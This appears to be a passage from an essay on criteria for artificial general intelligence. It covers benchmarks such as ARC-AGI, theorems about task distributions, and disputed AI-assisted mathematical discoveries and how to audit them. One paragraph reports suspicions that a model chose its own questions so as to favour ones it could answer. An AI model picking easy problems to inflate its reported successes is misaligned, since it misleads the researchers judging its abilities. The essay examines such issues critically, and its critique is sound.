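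Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American school mathematics competition, as an example of how convenient tasks mislead. Contestants sit it without calculators, so the questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score would not predict how it handles the same kind of problem with large, awkward numbers. Calling the score a measure of "mathematical reasoning" claims more than the questions can support, even if the model answered every question correctly and had never seen them before. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) makes the related point that nobody can determine whether a benchmark measures its target if that target is not clearly defined.

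### Weighting every possible task

One way to avoid an arbitrary choice of tasks is to include all of them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They scored an agent on every environment that a computer could simulate and gave the simpler environments more weight:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E**

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing an action given everything it has observed and done so far. *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one whose shortest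 program is 20 bits long has a weight of about 1 in a million.

An agent that has mastered one game earns only that game's term in the sum, so a high score requires success across a great many environments. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every input. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. The short program would then be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. Researchers can approximate Υ by sampling environments and setting a time limit, but the approximation is again a finite test.

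The weights also aren't neutral, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess would give chess a large weight. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this dependence can't be avoided and concluded that the measure is subjective. An environment containing human beings and their contracts, illnesses and jokes would also need an enormously long program in any ordinary language, so its weight is practically zero. Yet this is the environment most people have in mind when they ask about AGI. Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent able to learn in so many simple worlds would probably cope with ours too. That may be true, but it is a prediction about the agent and doesn't follow from the formula.

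### Generality relative to a task distribution

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) accepts that choosing tasks is unavoidable and makes the choice part of the definition. He defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. An agent is AGI relative to these if it satisfies nine axioms, which require breadth, adaptation within a task, transfer from earlier tasks, the ability to combine tasks, robustness to small changes, autonomy, good use of tools, well-calibrated confidence, and adherence to constraints.

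The breadth axiom requires that, on a task drawn from the distribution, the agent reach a set level of performance with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. When δ is 5 per cent, this is nearly the same as the pass-rate half of the schematic criterion.

In his relativity theorem, Majumdar states that an agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. His proof uses one distribution that puts all the weight on a single task the agent does well, and another that puts it all on a single task the agent does badly. The result is easy to accept, because the two mixes at the start of this section have the same effect and are less extreme. His more ambitious fragility theorem covers any agent that fails at least one task in the family. He describes it as showing that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can remove the agent's AGI status.

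The proof doesn't support that wording. It mixes a share η of a failed task into the distribution and requires η to be larger than δ. If testers tolerate 5 per cent failures, the theorem guarantees a reversal only once more than 5 per cent of the weight has moved. How little is enough in a given case depends on the agent's margin. If the agent already fails a share *f* of tasks, the verdict changes when:

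**η > (δ − f) / (1 − f)**

The system with a pass rate of 95.05 per cent has *f* = 4.95 per cent, so moving just over 0.05 per cent of the weight to tasks it always fails would disqualify it. A system that fails 1 per cent of tasks could still qualify after a shift of about 4 per cent. Every fixed threshold is fragile in this way for systems close to it. A companion theorem on robustness has a similar gap, since its proof works only if testers tolerate no failures.

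Another theorem bounds the expected gap between an agent's average performance on *n* tasks it has practised and its performance on fresh tasks from the same distribution. The expected gap is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* is the mutual information between the practised tasks and the trained agent, or roughly how much the agent has memorised about those tasks. With 1,000 tasks and *I* = 5 (in natural units), that is 10 percentage points. So if an agent memorises little, its score on practised tasks is a fair guide to its score on fresh ones. According to Majumdar's corollary, however, observed gains cannot reliably certify transfer when *I* is small. It is hard to see how that follows from the bound. The bound also covers only fresh tasks from the same distribution, whereas claims of generality are usually about tasks outside it.

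Majumdar also argues that no algorithm could certify AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which says that no program can always tell from another program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. But the theorem applies equally to simple properties, such as never printing the letter Q, and software engineers still test their programs. It rules out a perfect method for all possible agents, while a criterion for AGI only needs to work well for the few systems that people have built. The theorem also probably doesn't apply when there is a finite list of tasks and a time limit, because testers could in principle run the agent on every task.

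Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI are undefined unless they name a distribution, and that forecasts of its arrival are category errors. It seems right to require anyone who declares AGI to name a distribution, but the conclusion about forecasts goes too far. A car's fuel consumption also depends on where and how someone drives it, but people can compare cars and predict improvements once they agree on a driving cycle. Majumdar also allows a claim to cover a stated class of distributions instead of a single one. Testers could therefore require a system to pass under every mix from 90:10 to 50:50, for example, and report the worst result, which is 77.25 per cent for the system above. They would still have to justify their choice of class.

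### Ruling AGI out

Tests can more easily show that a system is not AGI, because they then need to capture only necessary conditions. Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes twelve such requirements and a set of tests for them called AGITB. He states that failing any one requirement rules out AGI, but passing all twelve does not establish it.

Šprogar's tests contain no language and no facts about the world. A system receives a stream of ten-bit signals, such as 0001001000, and has to predict the next one. In the test of generalisation, it first receives several patterns that each move one place to the right at every step and then vanish. It then receives a new pattern and must predict the same pattern shifted one place to the right. A system that had only memorised the earlier sequences would have no basis for an answer. Other tests check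 whether the system is sensitive to the order of its inputs, whether it can recognise a familiar sequence with one corrupted bit, and whether it slows down as it gains experience. Most of them run 5,000 times, and a single failure fails the whole set. Šprogar released the tests in April 2025 and knows of no independently verified system that has passed.

Because AGITB's tests are public, a programmer could build a system that passes them and does nothing else. Šprogar therefore counts a pass only if the developers did not know the tests, which becomes harder to ensure as the tests become better known.

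Failing the tests rules out AGI only if the twelve requirements are necessary, which Šprogar offers as a hypothesis. One requirement is that a system start with no knowledge of its environment, which excludes a language model that arrives already trained, however well it goes on to learn. Another is that every input leave a permanent trace, and he concedes that no system with a fixed amount of memory could satisfy this exactly. If this were literally necessary for general intelligence, it would be hard to explain how people are generally intelligent. Even when a requirement is sound, its test can be too narrow. By his own account, a system that ignored the order of the ten channels would fail the generalisation test even if it could generalise other kinds of rule.

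His proposed test of the hypothesis contains a logical slip. He says that an unintelligent system that met all twelve requirements would falsify it. Such a system would show that the requirements are not sufficient, but he has never claimed that they are. To show that one of them is unnecessary, a critic would need a generally intelligent system that did not meet it.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

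François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to the idea that skill at tasks shows intelligence at all. A developer can achieve almost any level of skill at a known task, either by building in the solution or by supplying enough training examples. A chess program's strength may therefore reflect its programmers' intelligence more than its own. Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how much the new tasks differed from that experience. If two students start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard of Finnish, one after three months and the other after ten years, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

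Under Chollet's definition, the system's 99.5 per cent pass rate is nearly irrelevant. Its 55 per cent pass rate is more informative, but Chollet would also want to know how much practice the system needed to improve on it.

Chollet published a benchmark with the paper, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only what he calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry. Each task has its own rule, so a memorised answer to one should not help with another. Most people find the tasks easy, but early language models solved hardly any. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. The higher score was above the associated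 prize's target of 85 per cent. By July 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks, had verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept its predecessor's format but used tasks that required combining several rules or applying them differently depending on context. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in that year's public competition solved 24 per cent of the tasks, at a cost of 20 cents per task. The competition strictly limits computing power, so commercial models running outside it could score higher. Google announced a score of 84.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026.

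ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and plan accordingly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games beforehand and that people can solve all of them. The scoring takes into account how many actions a player uses, as a measure of how much experience it needed, which makes it closer to Chollet's definition than a simple pass rate. At the benchmark's release, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent.

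GPT-6 Astra's two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, followed six months later. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. Astra's results depended on the harness and on the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

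| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It adds that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

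The headline is still too strong, because the model also made a large difference. Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol when both used the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations, tripled Sol's scores. Even then, Sol scored far below Astra.

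Whether 62.7 or 99.9 per cent is the fairer figure depends on what counts as the system. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and nobody would make them forget it between moves to make the comparison fair. By this reasoning, the adapter only gives Astra what human players already have. ARC Prize accepts that the question is legitimate, but believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, an expectation Astra does not meet.

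The adapter runs also contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that people would still use fewer actions than machines even when machines could finish the games. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. This is strong evidence that Astra learns quickly within a game. It doesn't settle how efficient Astra is in Chollet's sense, because the action count leaves out everything the model learned in training. People also bring years of experience to the games, and no one has a good way to compare that experience with a model's training.

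ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept to that after Astra's result. It gave this warning before anyone had scored even 1 per cent, so it can't have invented it to explain away Astra's result and protect its next benchmark. The games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals, unlike most of life. A few dozen kinds of game, however new to the player, are also only a small part of "any skill".

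### Breadth as evidence

Despite these objections, success on a set of tasks may still count as evidence that a system is general. People decide that a new colleague is intelligent by talking to her and watching her deal with a few different problems, without examining her brain, and they then expect her to handle new ones. Anyone who accepts this reasoning about people needs a justification for rejecting it about machines.

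In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their claim on this kind of breadth. They argued that the language models of the time were general in the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the media they handled, the languages they used and their ability to learn a new task from a prompt. They put most weight on this last ability. A chess program does what its designers foresaw, but a language model can often do a task competently from a user's description, even if no designer ever imagined it. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. On this view, a score of 55 per cent on unfamiliar tasks is a sign of generality, since a narrow system would score close to zero.

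In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) took the argument further, citing stronger models. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, where they work, they reject a single decisive test and consider three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, of the kind Turing's test examines. The second is expert achievement, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. They judge that frontier models have reached the first two tiers. They see no reason to require the third of machines, since we don't require it of people before calling them intelligent.

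How much a success should count depends on how likely it would have been without general intelligence. Take an exam that a generally intelligent candidate passes 95 per cent of the time and a candidate without general intelligence passes 5 per cent of the time. A pass is then 19 times as likely from the first as from the second, and someone who began with even odds should end up 95 per cent confident. Now suppose that training on similar questions lets 60 per cent of the candidates without general intelligence pass. The ratio falls to about 1.6, and the same pass should leave the observer only about 61 per cent confident. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the standard rule for updating on evidence.)

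Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede a version of this. They write that when a person passes a well-made law exam, we rightly assume she is competent at related work too, whereas a model's developers may have tuned it closely to the exam. The inference works for people because their abilities tend to be correlated and their training is limited, but a model's training is far larger and often secret. Testing a model on many tasks helps, because it is harder to prepare a system for a hundred unrelated exams than for one, and harder still to prepare it for problems written after its training ended. So the evidence that frontier models are general to some degree is considerably stronger than any single benchmark suggests. It is weaker evidence that they are as general as a person, since a system could do well across many tasks and still have gaps where people have none.

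Some philosophers deny that behaviour could ever be enough to show that a system is intelligent. An old counterexample is a look-up table that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation, which would pass any test of conversation without thinking at all. The example distinguishes performing well from being intelligent as a matter of definition, but it gives little reason to doubt real systems, because the table would be too large to build. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The practical worry is a system, like the one with the 99.5 and 55 per cent pass rates, that has memorised much of what testers are likely to ask and generalises poorly beyond it.

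Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a published reply to the *Nature* comment, argues that we know how language models generate text, and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. On his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain. This standard seems impossible to meet, since a computer program's mechanism fully explains every output. It would also be an odd standard for people, because explaining every word a woman said by the firing of her neurons would not show that she was unintelligent. Knowledge of the mechanism is useful for the narrower purpose of finding out whether a particular answer came from memory or from something more like reasoning.

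The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues' argument shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. In the loosest sense, an artificial system that can handle many kinds of problem has general intelligence, so it is AGI. But many people use "AGI" to mean a system with abilities as broad as a human's, and evidence that a system meets the loose definition doesn't show that it meets this stricter one.

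Those who think AGI has arrived often complain that sceptics abandon each test as soon as a machine passes it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which was no longer treated as a proxy for thinking after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The sceptics were right to abandon chess as a test, because Deep Blue could only play chess, which showed that a machine could play superbly without general intelligence. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 has not yet discredited that test in the same way, because Astra can do many other things. A sceptic who wants to dismiss that score should say which abilities it fails to predict and what result would change their mind.

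## Can novel discoveries show general intelligence?

A discovery criterion requires a system to find something true and previously unknown. It seems to avoid the main weakness of ordinary tests, which is that a system that has memorised most of what testers are likely to ask can score well and still generalise poorly. No system can have memorised a proof that nobody had found when its training ended. The AI results in mathematics in autumn 2026 made such criteria more attractive. Most people think of mathematics as very difficult, so success at research-level problems can make a model seem close to AGI, as Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) points out.

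### Proposed discovery criteria

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci based the Lovelace Test on her remark. An artificial agent passes if it produces an output that its designers cannot explain from its architecture, stored knowledge and core functions. The agent must also be able to repeat the process that produced the output, which rules out a hardware fluke.

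This definition does not require the output to be true, useful or new. The test mostly measures how well the designers understand their machine. The developers of a large language model can rarely explain why it produced a particular sentence, so an invented citation might pass as easily as a theorem. If researchers later learned to explain the output, the system would no longer pass.

In 2016, the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed a more demanding goal, the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build by 2050 an AI scientist that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize largely on its own. "Turing" refers to whether its peers could tell it from a human scientist. Kitano meant this as a goal for research, not as a definition of AGI. As a criterion, it would be slow to apply, because prize committees often wait decades to recognize a discovery. Narrow tools might also meet it. Half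 of the 2024 chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, a system that does little besides predict the structure of proteins.

Hassabis has proposed his own criterion for AGI, which is to train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes him as saying "if yes, it's AGI", though the article misprints the theory's date as 1950.

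The difficulty of this "Einstein test" depends heavily on the cut-off date. By 1911, Einstein had realised that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time in a single geometry, and other mathematicians had developed the calculus of curved spaces that general relativity needs. Combining these was still an enormous step, but a system trained only on knowledge up to 1850 would have much further to go. With a cut-off in early November 1915, little would be left to discover.

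A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from. A success would also be hard to interpret, because the testers know the answer and could give some of it away in their questions. Einstein had help too, from his friend Marcel Grossmann, who introduced him to the geometry of curved spaces in 1912.

People had also treated the Riemann hypothesis as an informal discovery criterion. After Alpöge announced the proof he had prepared with Claude, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Naming a result in advance prevents anyone from choosing it afterwards to suit a particular system. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, which quotes him, also reports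 that superforecasters had put the chance of anyone solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year at 10 per cent. Their surprise is evidence that AI is progressing faster than they expected, but it is weak evidence that its abilities are broad, because, as the article notes, a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### What counts as new

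In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished two kinds of novelty. An idea is psychologically new, or P-creative, if the person who has it never had it before, even if others have. It is historically new, or H-creative, if nobody has ever had it before. Every H-creative idea is therefore also P-creative, but a schoolchild who works out a well-known theorem for herself has had an idea that is only P-creative.

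These definitions need adjusting for a language model, because it may have learned an idea in training without anyone knowing. A result is P-new to a model if neither the training data nor anything the model could read during the task contained it, even in different words. It is H-new if no person or machine had found it before.

A test of ability needs only P-novelty, meaning that the result is new to whoever produces it. A pupil who reinvents a theorem shows as much originality as the person who first discovered it. H-novelty, meaning that the result is new to everyone, is useful to testers mainly because it guarantees P-novelty, since a model cannot have read a result that nobody had found.

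Unpublished answers offer nearly the same guarantee. In First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, mathematicians posed ten research problems that they had solved without publishing the solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. A correct answer would not have been H-new, but it would have been good evidence of originality, and the testers would have had a solution to compare it with. A criterion for AGI therefore doesn't need to require historic discoveries.

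Historical novelty can also be hard to establish. According to Understanding AI, Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared his work with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still working through the draft. If it is correct, Alpöge and Claude were not the first to prove the hypothesis, though their approach may be new.

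Boden also separated ideas that explore an existing way of thinking from ideas that transform it. OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, looks like exploration. In October 2026, the company announced a proof that the theory has a sound mathematical foundation, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten called it a very important milestone, but he believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof is better evidence of skill and stamina than of the kind of originality that Hassabis wants to test.

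The Riemann proof is harder to classify. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people value such problems partly because they expect the solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's Lean code is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains either.

### Discoveries by specialised systems

Most people never make a scientific discovery, so making one can't be necessary for general intelligence. It doesn't seem sufficient either, because specialised systems have also made real discoveries.

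In 2009, Ross King and colleagues described a laboratory robot called Adam in *Science*. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but not which genes coded for them. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism and databases of genes from other organisms to propose candidates. It then chose experiments, grew strains of yeast that lacked the candidate genes, and measured how different chemicals affected their growth. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the results supported 12 of them. Its findings were new to science, but Adam could do nothing outside this kind of experiment.

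FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023, used a more flexible component, a language model. It worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie on a line. The model wrote short programs for constructing such sets, an evaluator scored them, and the best programs went back into the prompt as examples for the next round. After about a million programs, FunSearch had found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. People had written the evaluator and most of the surrounding program, and the model improved one crucial function.

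A defender can reply that the criterion should require one system to make discoveries in unrelated fields, without people building a search procedure for each problem. This is a much better criterion. Adam would fail it, and FunSearch needs a new evaluator for every problem.

OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 comes closer to meeting it. The company published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems in algebra, geometry, number theory, logic, computer science and other fields. A single unreleased model produced most of the manuscripts. This range makes it hard to dismiss the model as a specialist like Adam.

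However, the fields are less varied than they sound, because a proof settles the question in all of them. A system could be very good at constructing proofs and poor at interpreting a messy experiment or a damaged manuscript. Epoch AI similarly expects progress on FrontierMath Erdős, its benchmark of open problems, to correlate somewhat with progress in mathematics generally, but does not treat the benchmark as a sample of all mathematics. To be good evidence of generality, the discoveries should come from fields where people establish truth in different ways. For example, a theorem and an enzyme whose function a laboratory later confirmed would together be better evidence than two theorems.

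### Solutions already in print

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are among the many questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, called the announcement a dramatic misrepresentation. On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post.

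Finding a forgotten solution is useful, and it can take skill when the old paper uses different terms. But the solution wasn't historically new, and the model had not worked it out for itself.

Within a few months, the record was more mixed. Storyboard18 reported in January 2026 that several Erdős problems had moved from "open" to "solved", with AI systems receiving some of the credit. Independent mathematicians judged that the systems had made progress on their own in some cases and had located earlier research in others. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a better-known problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The error of October 2025 is therefore no reason to dismiss later claims, but it does show that someone has to search the literature before counting a discovery, because a problem marked "open"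 in a database may already have been solved.

Published solutions also complicate comparisons after a real discovery, since later models may learn them in training. Epoch AI suggests removing the problems solved before a model's training cutoff, then comparing all models on the rest. It adds that failures are informative even without this correction. A later model that cannot solve a problem an earlier one solved is probably weaker at mathematics, especially as its training data may have included the answer.

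### Human contributions to the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time under the standard equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents, all running on an unreleased model, reached the result 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

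OpenAI's staff guided the agents during those 88 hours. They had begun on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they launched agents on all the open ones. They assigned some groups to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

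The rumour may also have mattered. Chess players find a winning move more easily in a puzzle than in a game because they know one exists.

Other mathematicians had done the groundwork. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to construct an external force that makes the equations break down. On 7 September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used this approach, with help from AI, to obtain a breakdown in a frictionless fluid. OpenAI published its proof less than a day later.

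Alpöge and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, and says the proofs differ significantly. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

There is also a dispute about whether the proof answers the right question. Most experts want to know whether a fluid can break down without any external force, but the official statement of the problem allows a force, and OpenAI's system used one. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the prize problem is settled but the main problem is not. Three mathematicians have since shown that the method works only with a highly contrived force. A criterion that counted solved Millennium problems would still give the result full credit.

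The proof has held up fairly well, though in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean code and the written paper contain different arguments. Hansen believes the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance, as TVP World notes, so it could not consider a prize before late 2028. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

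On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown without any external force, which would answer the question experts care about. Five days later, the numerical certificate that forms part of the evidence had yet to appear. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* also found no report from outside the team that anyone had checked whether the formal statement matched the real problem.

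### Dividing the credit between people and models

Alpöge has openly described how he and Claude divided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. He chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits that he is not yet an expert on those parts of the argument, and that his summary of them might make no sense. The proof was therefore joint work in which Claude was more than a tool.

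Researchers may contribute information as well as guidance. A laboratory might share its unpublished findings about an enzyme with a model, which then proposes what the enzyme does. If the findings contained the central idea, that idea was not P-new to the model, however novel it looked to everyone else. If they contained only background data, the model may have worked out the central idea itself. An announcement of the discovery would not show which happened, but a full record of what the researchers gave the model might.

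People can also influence a result by deciding what to ask and when to try again. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, OpenAI's work on First Proof was a "chaotic sprint" that included human prompting against the challenge's rules. The company later said that a simple prompting strategy would be enough for such problems. Testers could check claims like this, and measure how much guidance contributes, by running the same model once with expert guidance and once with only the problem statement.

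### Unreported failures

Suppose a system has one chance in a thousand of solving any given open problem. If its developers try it on 4,000 problems, they should expect about four solutions, and the probability of at least one is 98 per cent. An announcement of one solution would look the same if the system had tried only one problem. The count *d* in the schematic criterion therefore means little without the number of attempts.

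Failures also affect how far anyone should trust the successes. With *p* as the share of attempts that are really correct, *s* as the share of correct results that the verifier accepts and *f* as its false acceptance rate, the reliability of the accepted results is:

**share of accepted results that are correct = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)**

If a system correctly solves 1 per cent of 4,000 problems, it produces 40 correct solutions and 3,960 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts every correct solution and only 2 per cent of the wrong ones will let through 40 correct results and about 79 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the announced discoveries would be false. The same error rate would matter little on an exam where the system was usually right, but discoveries are rare, so even a small error rate can let through more false results than true ones.

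A proof checker avoids most of this because its *f* is close to zero if the formal statement accurately expresses the original claim. By late November, only about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's October release had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more.

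Outside experts have checked only a small part of the collection. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and told *New Scientist* that only seven seemed relevant. Only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas called the day of the release the start of a new era.

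OpenAI disclosed that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, which is more than many announcements reveal. If each of the 372 groups counts as one problem, it published results on about 9 per cent of the problems. That isn't a success rate, because the company published only results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some successes may be missing, and some of the published results may be wrong.

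Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve, so that others can judge whether its successes were concentrated in easier areas. Several mathematicians suspect that the model set some of its own questions, because these were so specialised or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model could have favoured questions it could answer, and a high count of solved problems would be less impressive.

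An earlier OpenAI announcement of ten advances in mathematics and computer science lacked the same information. The company said each advance had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) observed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

Epoch AI's approach is better suited to a criterion because it fixes the list of problems and the budget before the run. In its run on FrontierMath Erdős, the system solved 2 of 68 problems. The 66 failures make the two successes easier to interpret, because they show that the problems were hard and that the system was far from solving them reliably, at least with that budget.

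### Results from different models

The schematic criterion requires one system to have both a pass rate above 95 per cent and enough discoveries. The published benchmark scores were for GPT-6 Astra, but the unreleased model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, so the AGI Society's warning against pooling the achievements of different systems applies.

Outsiders can't assume that the unreleased model is better than Astra at everything, because a model can improve at mathematics while getting worse at something else, and nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test the unreleased model broadly. It may well be better at everything, in which case the warning would make little practical difference.

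Even "the unreleased model" was more than one system, because OpenAI was still training it and switched the agents to a newer version when one became available during the Navier–Stokes effort. The proof therefore came from at least two versions of a model, together with Codex, the software that coordinated the agents, and the staff who redirected them. Anyone who says that "the model" solved the problem should be able to name a version and repeat the run. The Lovelace Test requires a repeatable process, and other discovery criteria would be better if they did too.

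### An audit for discovery claims

A system that produces results it did not produce before may have gained an ability, but it may also have searched for longer, or its developers may have changed the verifier. In *Auditing Discovery Claims*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a two-sided audit to separate these explanations. It requires one kind of evidence that the system can do something now, and another kind that nobody could have certified it as able to do so before.

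They tried the audit on RNA design. An RNA strand folds when some of its bases pair with others. In simple structures these pairs are nested, like brackets inside brackets, but in a pseudoknot they cross. The task is to find a sequence that folds into a given shape, and the verifier is a program that predicts how a sequence will fold.

The evidence about the past is unusually firm here because the original verifier wrote every structure with dots and one type of bracket, a notation that cannot represent crossing pairs. This proves, without any experiment, that the verifier could never have certified a pseudoknot. The old system might still have produced pseudoknots that nobody recognised, so the researchers also tested it with newer predictors, and it solved none of 60 targets.

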